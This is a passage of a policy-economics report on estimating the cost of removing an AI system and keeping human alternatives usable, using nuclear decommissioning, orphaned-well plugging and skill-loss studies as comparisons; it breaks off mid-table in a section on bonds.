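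Dismantled US reactors are a better test of the method, although one reactor can't establish an average. The owner of Connecticut Yankee, a pressurised-water reactor, finished dismantling it in 2007. In 2000 the federal energy regulator accepted an estimate of about $436 million for the costs from that year to 2023. By 2004 the owner's estimate was about $831 million. The owner had dismissed its main contractor and taken over the work itself, and spent-fuel storage, security and insurance had all become more expensive. Comparing the final bill with the NRC's minimum would exaggerate the formula's error, because the bill includes spent-fuel storage, which the formula leaves out.

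In a 2011 Harvard Business Review article, Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier compared budgets with outcomes for 1,471 information technology (IT) projects. The average overrun was 27%, but one project in six overran by an average of 200%, costing about three times its budget. A planner who allows only for the average overrun would have far too little money for a project like these.

Canada's Giant Mine shows how the list of work can grow. Decades of gold production near Yellowknife left 237,000 tonnes of arsenic trioxide, a poisonous dust, in underground chambers. The owner went into receivership in 1999, and the federal government took on the cleanup. In the early 2010s the government expected the cleanup to cost a little over C$900 million, but by 2022 the estimate was C$4.38 billion. Between the two estimates, an environmental assessment added 26 requirements, including stricter treatment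 of the mine's water, and engineers replaced preliminary designs with detailed ones. Because the estimates cover different amounts of work, the nearly fivefold increase doesn't measure how wrong the original prices were.

Some sites are easier to estimate than others. The operators of the 11 Magnox stations understood the work, whereas many of Sellafield's oldest buildings are one-offs with poor records. It also helps to have somewhere to send the waste, as the difference between Texas and South Carolina showed. Britain still has no permanent underground store for its most hazardous waste. The planned opening has slipped from 2040 to the 2050s at the earliest, so Sellafield will have to build more temporary stores.

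### Estimating an AI removal

A regulator overseeing thousands of AI deployers might want a formula for estimating removal costs. The NRC could write one for reactors because engineers had studied the dismantling of two reference reactors in detail, and a formula for AI would need similar studies of real removals. It would also need a measure of how much an organisation depends on its model. The number of users is easy to count but may be a poor measure, because removing a model that a thousand people use to tidy up their emails may cost less than removing one that ten people use to approve loans.

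Until such studies exist, a deployer has to build its estimate from tasks. For each item in the inventory, the planner lists the work needed to reach the agreed end state. Suppliers can quote prices for software and engineers. The cost of working without the model is harder to guess, but a deployer can measure it in advance, which Sellafield's planners often cannot do for work on a sealed silo. The deployer can disconnect the model in one office for a week and count the hours staff work. If each assessor clears 15 claims a day by hand and the office receives 500 a day, it needs 34 assessors to keep up.

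The planner should then compare the total with past IT replacements, preferably the organisation's own. The comparison has to use estimates made at the same stage of each project, since a budget revised a month before completion will look very accurate. IT projects are a reasonable guide to the cost of replacing software and connecting it to other systems. They are less useful for estimating the cost of retraining people who have lost a skill or reopening old decisions, for which past training programmes and compensation schemes are probably better guides.

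The planner then adds a contingency, an allowance for costs that cannot be predicted individually. The NRC's reference estimates include a 25% contingency. The example of the invented insurer, whose planners forgot $0.6 million of retraining, can show the effect of such an allowance.

| Estimate at the start | $ million |
|---|---|
| The planners' original list | 2.0 |
| Original list plus 25% | 2.5 |
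| Complete list, including retraining | 2.6 |
| Complete list plus 25% | 3.25 |
| Complete list plus the average IT overrun of 27% | 3.3 |
| Complete list with an overrun of 200% | 7.8 |

A 25% contingency on the original list would not quite have paid for the forgotten retraining. But the planner should not add both 25% and 27%. Past overruns already include the surprises that a contingency is meant to cover, and the budgets in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's sample may have had their own contingencies.

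The right contingency also depends on how much risk of a shortfall the deployer can accept. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's accounts use a P50 estimate, which is as likely to be too low as too high. That may suit a government that can provide more money later, but it is risky for a locked account that nobody will top up.

A P50 figure can also be well below the average. Suppose a removal is equally likely to cost $1.0 million, $1.1 million or $3.0 million. The P50 figure is $1.1 million, but the average is $1.7 million. Sellafield's range is lopsided in the same way. In 2024 the authority estimated the cost at £136 billion, within a range of £116 billion to £253 billion.

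Finally, the deployer should publish the basis of the estimate, or at least give it to the regulator. UK Government Investments, which oversees the government's stakes in public bodies, has called for fuller cost disclosure and standard tests of how nuclear estimates respond to changed assumptions. For an AI removal, the deployer should give the end state, the task list, anything left out, the price year, the contingency and the chance that the real cost will be higher. It should also explain every change since the previous version, so that readers can tell whether the estimate rose because tasks were added or because wages went up.

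A removal estimate can usually omit discounting. If the insurer expected to spend $6.0 million in five years, discounting at 1.64%, the Treasury's current after-inflation rate for spending three to five years away, would reduce the figure to about $5.5 million. That difference is smaller than the cost of the retraining that the planners forgot.

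## Projecting how the cost changes with delay

An estimate gives the cost of removal on one date. Whoever sets the money aside also has to project how that cost will change if removal happens five or fifty years later. Delay usually makes wells and nuclear sites more expensive to clean up, for several unrelated reasons. But it can make a reactor easier to dismantle, because radioactivity decays.

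### Why waiting usually costs more

Reversal often costs more after a delay because there is more to remove. Alberta's estimate for cleaning up its orphaned wells reached a record C$1.66 billion in 2026 after operators left thousands more behind (Riley, 2026, *Alberta's orphan well costs reach new record*). Colorado has 994 orphaned wells, and operators may soon abandon another 1,200 (Jaffe, 2026). The total cost can double without any single well becoming harder to plug, so a planner should record the number of items separately from the cost of each.

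Physical decay raises the cost of each item. As the steel and cement that line a well deteriorate, gas and polluted water can leak out. In December 2023 an unplugged well on a ranch in west Texas began leaking contaminated water at 14,000 gallons an hour, and the water eventually covered more than 300 acres. The well had no operator, so the state regulator paid $2.5 million to plug it and clean up, according to the New Mexico Legislative Finance Committee's *Policy Spotlight* (2025).

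Missing records make the work harder to plan. A contractor needs to know how deep a well is to bring the right rig, but Boutot and colleagues (2022), cited in the National Academies' *The Orphan Well Problem* (2026), found a recorded depth for only 49% of the orphaned wells they studied. New Mexico lists at least 54,000 wells as plugged, but 36% of them have no genuine plugging date, and some of those may still be open. Early drillers often kept no records, so delay is not always to blame. But contractors fill the gaps by asking people who have worked in the local oilfield for decades, which gets harder as those people retire. The National Academies also report that fewer workers now have the skills to plug wells.

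Standards can tighten while an owner waits. The American Petroleum Institute, which writes technical standards for the oil industry, published its first manual of recommended practices for plugging wells only in 2021. Wells that New Mexico operators plugged before the 1990s may not meet modern requirements. Standards can also loosen, as the NRC proposed for radiation in 2026, so a projection should allow for both.

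Prices can rise much faster than general inflation. Before 2021, New Mexico paid about $50,000 on average to plug a well. By 2026 the average was $250,000, according to *Plugging the gap* by IEEFA, an energy-finance research institute. Five years of corrosion can't explain a fivefold increase. IEEFA blames the state for failing to control its costs, as the legislature's evaluators had already done. Competition for workers may also have contributed, because federal plugging grants began to arrive in 2022 and the state draws on the same contractors as the oil companies.

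Finally, guarding, insuring and maintaining the site costs money every year without bringing the end state any closer. Through these costs, 20 extra years helped add billions of pounds to the undiscounted cost of Britain's Magnox stations. An organisation that has decided to replace an AI model likewise keeps paying for the old one until the replacement works.

### What plugged wells reveal about cost

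*Decommissioning Orphaned and Abandoned Oil and Gas Wells* (Raimi, Krupnick and colleagues, 2021) measured how much several of these factors affect cost. It collected the costs of plugging more than 19,500 US wells, of which more than 7,500 had records complete enough to analyse. Most of the data came from regulators in Kansas, Montana, Pennsylvania and Texas, who had hired contractors to plug orphaned wells. An oil company supplied figures for several hundred of its own wells in New Mexico and Texas. The costs below are in 2019 dollars.

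| Work done | Wells | Median cost | Average cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging only | 6,217 | $14,451 | $20,318 | $2.2 million |
| Plugging and restoring the surface | 1,527 | $52,629 | $75,579 | $1.6 million |

The paper's abstract rounds the averages to $20,000 and $76,000 but calls them medians, and the National Academies repeat the mistake. The difference matters because a state that budgeted the median cost for each well would run out of money.

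The researchers then used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding the others constant. Their model predicts the natural logarithm of the cost, so a coefficient of b multiplies the cost by e^b. The last column lists this multiplier.

| Difference between wells | Coefficient | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Another 1,000 feet of depth | 0.20 | +22% |
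| Under 20 years old, compared with 60 or more | −0.23 | −21% |
| 20 to 40 years old, compared with 60 or more | −0.17 | −16% |
| 40 to 60 years old, compared with 60 or more | −0.09 | −9% |
| One more well in the same contract | −0.03 | −3% per well |
| Surface restored as well | 1.18 | +225% |

Raimi and colleagues read the coefficients directly as percentages, and report a 20% increase for each 1,000 feet and 118% for restoring the surface. This shortcut works only for small coefficients. It leads them to report that costs in Montana are 115% lower than in Pennsylvania, which is impossible. Converting the coefficient correctly gives 68% lower.

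A regulator can control how many wells it puts in each contract. If the 3% saving holds for each added well, a contract for ten wells costs about 24% less per well than a contract for one. Contractors can spread the cost of paperwork and moving equipment across the wells. Larger contracts may also attract more competitive bids. A regulator could save money by waiting until it has several neighbouring wells to plug, as long as none of them is leaking.

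The estimated effect of surface restoration is large but uncertain. Texas is the only state for which the researchers had both plugging-only jobs and jobs that included restoration. The restored Texas wells appear to be the oil company's, while the state paid for the plugging-only jobs. The company told the researchers that it does more than the rules require, so part of the cost difference may come from who did the work.

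The depth effect seems to explain only part of the recent rise in Texas plugging costs. The average cost of plugging an orphaned well there rose 134%, from $23,807 in 2016 to $55,629 in 2026 (Cowan, 2026, *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise*). Over the same decade, the average depth rose by about 1,160 feet (61%), to 3,062 feet. At 22% per 1,000 feet, the extra depth would have raised the cost by about 26%, and prices and everything else by a further 85% or so. The split is rough, because Cowan's depths are for wells already plugged and the costs are for wells still waiting to be plugged.

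### Old wells are not young wells plus time

Raimi and colleagues found that wells aged 60 or more cost about 26% more to plug than similar wells under 20. They compared different wells rather than tracking the same wells over time, so their result doesn't establish that leaving a well for another half-century would add a quarter to its cost.

Old wells were built differently from newer ones. Before the 1930s, drillers typically left the hole without cement and sometimes without steel casing, according to the National Academies. In Appalachia, people pulled casing out of wells for scrap during the world wars.

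Suppose, as an extreme case, that wells drilled in 1930 cost $60,000 each to plug and wells drilled in 1990 cost $40,000, no matter when they are plugged. A researcher who compared them in 2020 would find that the older wells cost 50% more, even though waiting had not raised the cost of plugging either group.

The choice of which wells to plug can also make the data misleading. States usually start with the wells that most threaten health or groundwater, so an 80-year-old well may be plugged early because it is leaking, while sound wells of the same age stay unplugged and out of the data.

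Following one well over time would avoid most of these problems, since its depth, location and original construction stay the same. But a well is normally plugged only once, so nobody can observe the cost at two ages. The closest substitute would be to inspect the same wells every few years, ask contractors for a new quote each time, and adjust the quotes for inflation. A deployer can do the same with an AI system by estimating each year what it would cost to remove the system and reach the same end state.

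Newer data also suggest that age has a modest effect on cost. Raimi and Cilento (2026), in *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells*, studied 2,158 sites in six states, most of them cleaned up with federal money. The average cost was $67,381 and the median was about $35,000, in 2024 dollars. When they excluded the most expensive 1% of sites, each additional year of age was associated with $110 in added cost. The figure was $285 when they also excluded sites where contractors had restored the surface without plugging a well. At $285 a year, fifty years would add $14,250, or about a fifth of the average cost.

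That estimate has the same weakness as any cross-section. It is also less reliable because some wells, particularly in Pennsylvania, had no recorded starting date, so the researchers assumed that production began in 1900.

The year the job was done affected its cost far more than the well's age did. Jobs done in 2025 cost about $47,000 less than comparable jobs in 2024, and Raimi and Cilento could not explain why. At $285 a year, a well would have to age more than 160 years to change the cost by that much. A planner who projects cost from age alone could miss most of what will change it.

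### When waiting makes the job easier

Cobalt-60, a major source of radiation inside a recently shut-down reactor, has a half-life of 5.27 years. The share remaining after t years is (1/2)^(t/5.27), or about 27% after 10 years, 2% after 30 and 0.14% after 50. As it decays, workers can get closer to contaminated equipment and stay there longer, which makes dismantling safer and can make it cheaper.

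Most of this benefit comes early. Waiting from year 50 to year 60 removes only another 0.1% of the original cobalt-60. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, notes that technical studies found little benefit in delaying the dismantling of US power reactors beyond the 60 years the NRC normally allows.

Even after decay, parts from inside the reactor vessel can remain so radioactive that workers have to cut them up underwater by remote control, according to Power Magazine. Some of that radiation comes from the remaining cobalt-60 and some from substances that last much longer.

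Owners also have practical reasons to wait. The first reactor at the Dresden plant in Illinois shut down in the late 1970s, but its owner planned to save money by dismantling it together with the two newer ones, according to Inside Climate News' *Decommissioning a Nuclear Plant Can Cost $1 Billion and Take Decades*. Italy originally chose long storage for its closed reactors largely because it had nowhere to send the waste.

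According to Lindberg, the British operator Nuclear Electric considered waiting almost 130 years to dismantle its reactors, because its 1991 analysis found a long wait most cost-effective. Such comparisons depend on the discount rate, and a high rate can make a long delay look cheap even if the work never gets easier.

Owners who wait to dismantle a reactor risk losing the staff who know where the old leaks were and which drawings are wrong. The World Nuclear Association's *Decommissioning Nuclear Facilities* counts access to their skills as an advantage of immediate dismantling. Geoffrey Rothwell, then principal economist at the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, advised owners to start as early as possible, according to Reuters Events' *US utility’s deferred reactor clean-up shows cost pressure on early closures*. He warned that delay also exposes owners to spreading leaks, stricter rules and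 investment losses.

A small difference between the growth of costs and the growth of a fund can leave the fund well short after several decades. Suppose a fund holds exactly enough to dismantle a reactor today. If costs grow one percentage point a year faster than the fund, after 50 years it will pay for only about 61% of the job, and the owner may no longer exist to make up the shortfall. If the fund grows one point a year faster than costs, it will hold about 64% more than the job needs.

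Upkeep can also use up the savings from delay. If storage costs a hypothetical $5 million a year, the owner gains from waiting 50 years only if dismantling becomes more than $250 million cheaper, ignoring inflation and investment returns.

Waiting a few decades therefore makes most sense at a site like Dresden, where other reactors are still running and the guards and engineers are already there. The argument for starting promptly is stronger at an isolated site that has somewhere to send the waste and an experienced workforce about to leave. The right choice for a reactor depends on these conditions as well as on cobalt-60.

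### A benefits agency that keeps adding uses

An AI system can become more expensive to remove, even though software doesn't corrode, as an organisation finds new uses for it and staff stop practising the old procedure. A simple model of an imaginary benefits agency, with all its inputs invented, illustrates how quickly the cost could rise.

The agency connects its AI model to 10 more programs or forms each year. Replacing one of these integrations costs $50,000 in year 1, and the price rises 5% a year after that. The agency also has 200 caseworkers who could decide claims by hand before the model arrived. Each year, 20% of those still in practice lose it, and restoring one person's skill costs $15,000 whenever it happens. In year t, the removal cost is:

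cost = 10t × $50,000 × 1.05ᵗ⁻¹ + 200 × (1 − 0.8ᵗ) × $15,000

The first part of the formula is the cost of replacing the integrations, and the second is the cost of retraining. The costs in the table are in millions of dollars and rounded separately.

| Year | Integrations | Replacement | Caseworkers out of practice | Retraining | Removal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.50 | 40 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
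| 2 | 20 | 1.05 | 72 | 1.08 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 30 | 1.65 | 98 | 1.46 | 3.12 |
| 4 | 40 | 2.32 | 118 | 1.77 | 4.09 |
| 5 | 50 | 3.04 | 134 | 2.02 | 5.06 |
| 10 | 100 | 7.76 | 179 | 2.68 | 10.43 |

If a regulator fixed a bond at the year-1 cost of $1.1 million, the bond would cover 22% of the cost in year 5 and 11% in year 10. Raising the bond by 5% a year to keep up with prices would increase the year-5 coverage only to 26%, because most of the growth in cost comes from having more work to do.

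The removal cost rises by $3.96 million between years 1 and 5. The 40 extra integrations account for $2.0 million of the increase at year-1 prices, lost practice for $1.42 million and higher prices for $0.54 million. Stopping each kind of growth after year 1 also shows what drives the result.

| What changes after year 1 | Year-5 cost, $ million | Share a $1.1 million bond covers |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds of growth continue | 5.06 | 22% |
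| Replacement prices stay flat | 4.52 | 24% |
| No more caseworkers lose practice | 3.64 | 30% |
| The agency adds no integrations | 2.62 | 42% |
| No new integrations and no more lost practice | 1.21 | 91% |

The number of integrations matters most and is the easiest input to check, because the agency can count them. The 20% rate of skill loss is much harder to defend without testing what caseworkers can still do. Restoring a skill might also cost more than $15,000 if the person who had it has left and the agency must train a newcomer.

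The model also treats integrations as independent. In practice, one program may feed another, so the agency might have to replace several at once, or might need only one replacement for all of them. The model also leaves out the cost of correcting records, reopening decisions and running two systems during the changeover. Adding these would raise the cost in every year, but the effect on its growth would depend on how many decisions the AI system influences.

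The cost of retraining levels off by itself, because the agency has only 200 caseworkers and retraining them all would cost at most $3.0 million. If the agency stopped adding integrations after year 5 and prices stayed flat from then on, the total cost of reversal would climb slowly towards $6.0 million.

The total would fall only with something stronger, such as rapidly improving tools for replacing software. Suppose the price of replacing an integration fell by 10% a year from the start instead of rising by 5%. The total would be $3.66 million in year 5 and peak at about $4.7 million in year 12. In year 20 it would still be $4.3 million, more than two-thirds of it for retraining. If the agency had instead retired every integration by then, only the retraining cost would remain, about $3.0 million.

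Some of the costs outside the model could fall with time, as the radioactivity of cobalt-60 does. Old cases close and deadlines for appeals pass, so the agency may have fewer decisions to reopen. That would lower its bill, but only because people it had wrongly refused had lost the right to appeal.

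## Measuring dependence on an AI system and keeping alternatives usable

The cost of removing the AI system from the imaginary benefits agency depended partly on an invented rate of skill loss. Few researchers have studied what people can still do after an automated system is gone, and their findings conflict.

### What people could do once the system was off

The closest record of a real removal involves accounting software that was not AI. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish IT services company with almost 1,000 employees. For more than ten years, its accountants had used a specialised program to calculate depreciation, the yearly fall in the value of assets such as equipment. Finnish companies can report different depreciation in their accounts and their tax returns, and the program kept the two consistent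 and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 the company moved to a general accounting system, and the accountants had to do these calculations in spreadsheets.

One accountant had lost the skill, and another, who started this work after the program arrived, had never learned it. The accountants struggled to specify what the new system should do because they did not know everything the old one did. The company left out a function that somebody had dismissed as a "luxury feature". That function had allocated depreciation differences to individual assets, and the accountants took about a year to notice that nobody was doing this.

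The accountants regained their skills by studying the rules, taking courses and writing manuals together. They also copied the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet, checked their new calculations against the program's past results, and paid its supplier for advice on the hardest cases. Frimpong cites this study in arguing that removing a system does not restore the human capacity it displaced. The accountants' recovery took time, outside help and access to the old program.

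The researchers did 18 interviews, but only three interviewees had used both systems. Nobody tested the accountants' skills before or after the change, or added up what the recovery cost. The case establishes that a reliable system can hide a loss of skill for years, but planners can't use it to estimate how common that is.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how well 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without this help. They compared 795 unassisted procedures from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The share of procedures in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from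 28.4% to 22.4%.

A fall of six percentage points in three months is alarming, but the study's design can't show that AI caused it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the patients, the season or a longer trend could have changed the rate. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

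A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was taken away (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers counted the procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
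|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI on. After its removal, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from where it started. The inexperienced group's apparent gain, from 31.9% to 36.3%, almost vanished once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each procedure. Three doctors with below-average detection rates did few colonoscopies after the removal, which raised the group's overall rate.

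The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). At the bottom of that range, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. Most of the doctors used the AI for only about 100 procedures, whereas the Finnish accountants relied on their program for years. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have had little reason to rely on it.

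Neither colonoscopy study supports a particular yearly rate of skill loss, whether the benefits agency's 20% or any other.

### Months or years?

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees warned that American companies were repeating with AI a mistake they had made with Chinese network equipment. The report (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026) concerns Chinese open-weight models, which companies can download, adapt and run themselves. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the chairmen warned that removing such models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

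In the report's foreword, the chairmen are more restrained about AI. Their "years" and "billions" refer to foreign technology of the kind sold by Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace. They write that replacing AI models can take "months of work", and that finding every adapted copy is far harder than finding a radio on a tower.

The most specific estimate of switching time comes from the delivery company DoorDash. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each with at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. DoorDash had a reason to sound flexible because Congress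 was asking about its Chinese models, but its estimate is still the best evidence in the public accounts of the report.

Airbnb's figures are less useful for measuring dependence because they cover only how much its models are used, and a company can use a model heavily and still be able to replace it in a week. One of its assistants, built on a Chinese model, handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.

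The committees have stronger evidence that companies and regulators may not know which models are in use. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding product Cursor, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the base model. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that spending can therefore be a poor measure of how widely companies use these models. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product and where they came from.

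### The case that AI is nothing like a mine

A mine leaves a pit even if nobody wants coal anymore, and a well can leak long after its owner has dissolved, but an AI model doesn't pollute once nobody runs it. If a company that relied on a model goes bankrupt, most of its need for a replacement disappears too, and no regulator has to hire a contractor to make a site safe.

Models are also much easier to replace than reactors. Many take and return ordinary text, so a program written for one can often use another after modest changes. Fortune (2026) reported in July that consumer-facing companies were turning to cheaper Chinese models as their AI costs rose. DoorDash's technology chief had called a Moonshot AI model better and cheaper.

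Competition should make switching even cheaper. Suppliers can win customers from rivals by accepting requests in the format those customers already use and helping them move. A customer that has downloaded a model's weights can also keep running that model while testing a new one.

AI agents can now also do much of the migration work. They can search an organisation's code for every call to the old model, rewrite those calls, run past cases through both models and list the answers that differ. Retiring oil wells has not become easier in this way, because wells got deeper and crews scarcer. If the tools keep improving, an AI system may be cheaper to replace in its tenth year than in its first, and a regulator that kept increasing the required bond would be tying up money unnecessarily.

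### Swapping a model is not the same as working without one

Those arguments are convincing for switching from one model to another, and a regulator should not assume that the cost of switching rises every year. They are much weaker when an organisation has to work without AI.

In year 5 the benefits agency would pay $3.04 million to replace integrations and $2.02 million to retrain caseworkers. If AI agents cut the integration cost by 90%, moving to another model would cost about $0.3 million plus testing, because caseworkers could carry on as before. Switching to work without AI would still cost about $2.3 million. Agents could write manuals and practice cases, but caseworkers would still have to spend the hours learning.

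The reason for the removal determines which of these costs the agency faces. The agency can switch to another model after a price rise, a dispute with the supplier or a ban on one country's models. It needs people to do the work if a court rules that a human must make each decision, if researchers find a flaw common to every available model, or if a failure at a shared cloud host cuts off all its suppliers at once.

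A swap can also unintentionally become a partial removal. The Finnish company bought a replacement, but the new system did less than the old one, and the accountants had to do the remaining work. An organisation that changes models should therefore compare everything the two systems do, including tasks done without a user's request.

Some skills are not worth preserving. The Finnish accountants' manager valued the knowledge his team had regained, but thought that thin profit margins made more automation inevitable. Still, a Finnish accountant can be legally responsible for a tax report that software produced, and needs to understand it well enough to notice a wrong number. Keeping people able to do the work matters most when the work can't wait and a person remains answerable for the result. A benefits office meets both conditions, and its claimants can go hungry if payments stop.

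### Four things to measure

The most direct way to measure dependence is a drill in which the organisation disconnects the model and records how long it takes before the alternative can handle a normal day's work at the agreed accuracy. It should run one drill with a replacement model and one with people, because the results may differ by months. If benefits have to go out within five days and switching to manual work takes twelve, payments would be a week late.

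Drills can easily make an organisation look better prepared than it is. Staff who have had a month's notice will prepare, and a short exercise won't test anything the system does once a year. The Finnish accountants would probably have passed a one-week test. Staff can include rare tasks in a drill by redoing an old year-end or annual review from saved data and comparing their results with the originals.

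The share of work that staff can do without the AI needs a separate test. The organisation can give randomly chosen employees past cases with known answers and record their accuracy and speed. The sample should include people hired after the AI was introduced, because some of them will never have learned the manual method.

Small tests can detect only large losses of skill. Suppose caseworkers used to decide 90% of test cases correctly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 85%, the agency would need about 680 cases each from before and after. It would need still more if each caseworker decided several, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. An agency that tests 30 cases a year could lose a good deal of skill before the results clearly showed it.

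The number of usable suppliers is usually smaller than the number of companies selling AI. A supplier should count only if its model passes the organisation's own test, can take the full workload and is legal for that use. Products built on the same model should count as one supplier. For example, suppose an agency has approved five products, but three run on the same model and a fourth can't handle the volume. The agency has two usable suppliers, and if it currently uses the shared model, it has one alternative. The Composer 2 case is a reason to ask sellers which model their product is built on. The agency should also check whether its alternatives run on the same cloud host, since one outage could stop them all.

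Finally, the organisation should estimate how many integrations are missing from its inventory. It can do this with two independent searches. Suppose staff list 40 integrations, while a record of network traffic reveals 50, and 32 appear in both. The staff list therefore includes 32 of the 50 found in the traffic, or 64%. If it includes the same share of all integrations, the total is:

40 ÷ 0.64 = 62.5

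About 22 integrations are missing from the staff list. The traffic record shows 18 of them, so roughly four remain unknown. The true number is probably higher, because both searches are likely to miss an obscure integration. Network traffic also can't show when an employee pastes the model's answers into a spreadsheet.

A planner who repeats these measurements each year can use the observed trend instead of inventing growth rates. Averaging them into a single score would be a mistake because it could hide a serious weakness. For example, an agency with six usable suppliers but no caseworkers who can decide claims by hand is well protected against a contract dispute, but an outage could stop its work completely.

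People have to keep using an alternative for it to stay usable. The Finnish program had built-in explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely read them because the program worked so well. An organisation could have some staff decide a small share of cases by hand every month, and it could send another share to a second supplier. It could also keep a readable copy of the old system, which the accountants found valuable after the change.

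### How much is a fallback worth?

Practice costs money every year, and the organisation may never need it. Suppose the benefits agency could keep all 200 caseworkers in practice for $200,000 a year, or $1,000 each. Over five years this would cost $1.0 million. If the agency then had to return to manual work, it would avoid the $2.02 million retraining bill. Ignoring interest, the spending pays for itself only if the chance of that happening is above:

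1.0 ÷ 2.02 = 0.495

That is a chance of about one in two, and few managers would think a return to manual work within five years that likely. If retraining costs were the only consideration, most organisations would do better to let the skill lapse and pay to rebuild it if they had to.

The result changes when the agency counts harm from outages. Assume that each year there is a 10% chance of an outage that would cause $1.0 million of harm, and that practised caseworkers could prevent all of it. Keeping caseworkers in practice then has an expected benefit of $0.5 million over five years, whether or not the agency ever removes the system. Assume also that if the agency removed the system permanently, claimants would suffer another $3.0 million of harm while caseworkers relearned the job.

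| What the agency counts | Break-even chance of removal |
|---|---|
| Retraining only | 1.0 ÷ 2.02 = 50% |
| Retraining and outages | (1.0 − 0.5) ÷ 2.02 = 25% |
| Retraining, outages and harm during a removal | (1.0 − 0.5) ÷ (2.02 + 3.0) = 10% |

Claimants bear most of that harm, so a manager who looks only at the agency's budget will use the first row, while a regulator has reason to insist on the third row. The amounts are invented, and a real agency would have to estimate them from its own caseload.

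These calculations also assume that the agency commits for five years, but in practice it can reconsider as it learns more. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when to develop a piece of wild land if nobody can reverse the development and its benefits are uncertain. Preserving the land for now lets a planner learn more before deciding whether to develop it. The extra value of keeping the choice open while learning is called quasi-option value, and it exists even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

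Suppose there is a 30% chance that the benefits agency will have to return to manual work at the end of year 5, and that a court ruling at the end of year 1 will settle whether it must. Suppose also, at first, that if the agency skips practice in year 1, it loses the whole skill and must later pay the full $2.02 million to rebuild it. This example leaves out the harm to claimants.

Paying for practice in year 1 lets the agency act on the ruling. If it has to return to manual work, it can spend another $0.80 million on practice over four years and avoid the $2.02 million bill, saving $1.22 million. A 30% chance of that saving is worth $0.37 million. Without a ruling, the agency would have no reason to continue after year 1, because it would spend $0.80 million to avoid an expected cost of $0.61 million. The quasi-option value is therefore $0.37 million, more than the $0.20 million that a year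 of practice costs.

But the caseworkers' skill fades gradually. In the benefits-agency model, only 40 of the 200 lose practice in the first year, and retraining them costs $0.60 million. The agency could wait for the ruling, then retrain those 40 and start paying for practice if it had to. The table compares the plans, in millions of dollars.

| Plan | Cost if manual work returns (30%) | Cost if it does not (70%) | Expected cost |
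|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for all five years | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Never pay for practice | 2.02 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Pay in year 1, then follow the ruling | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Wait for the ruling, then start paying if necessary | 1.40 | 0 | 0.42 |

Waiting comes out slightly cheaper than paying from the start. Keeping a choice open is worth most when a short delay would do lasting damage. That makes the case for paying early weaker for a skill that fades slowly and can be relearned than for an undocumented procedure known only to somebody who retires next month, or the last working copy of the old software. The procedure and the software are cheap to preserve now and may be impossible to recover later, so they should come first in the budget.

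The agency could then keep a small group of caseworkers in practice. Training 40 of them would cost $40,000 a year and avoid a fifth of the retraining bill, so the break-even chance would still be about one in two if the agency counted only the savings on retraining. But if those 40 took the most urgent claims during an outage, they might prevent far more than a fifth of the harm.

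## Setting the amount of the bond

Keeping some staff in practice makes a removal cheaper, but someone still has to pay the remaining cost. A regulator who wants that money secured in advance must decide how much to demand. US oil and gas regulators have been setting such amounts for a century, and have often left them unchanged for decades while costs rose.

The federal government has required producers on public land to post bonds since the 1920s. The judgment-proof problem is especially serious in natural gas because most producers are small or medium-sized, according to the Brookings Institution's Hamilton Project (2023).

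### One bond for many wells

A per-well bond secures a separate sum for each well, sometimes based on the well's depth. A per-lease bond covers all of an operator's wells on one lease. A blanket bond covers all of an operator's wells across a larger area, such as a state, for a single sum. The Bureau of Land Management accepts lease bonds and statewide blanket bonds, and sets a minimum amount for each.

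A blanket bond can leave very little money for each well. Before 2024, the federal minimum for a statewide bond was $25,000, and Taxpayers for Common Sense points out that an operator with 100 wells posted the same bond as one with 10. The table divides that amount, and the $500,000 minimum that replaced it, among different numbers of wells and compares each share with the bureau's average removal cost of $71,000 per well.

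| Wells | Removal cost | $25,000 bond, per well | Share covered | $500,000 bond, per well | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
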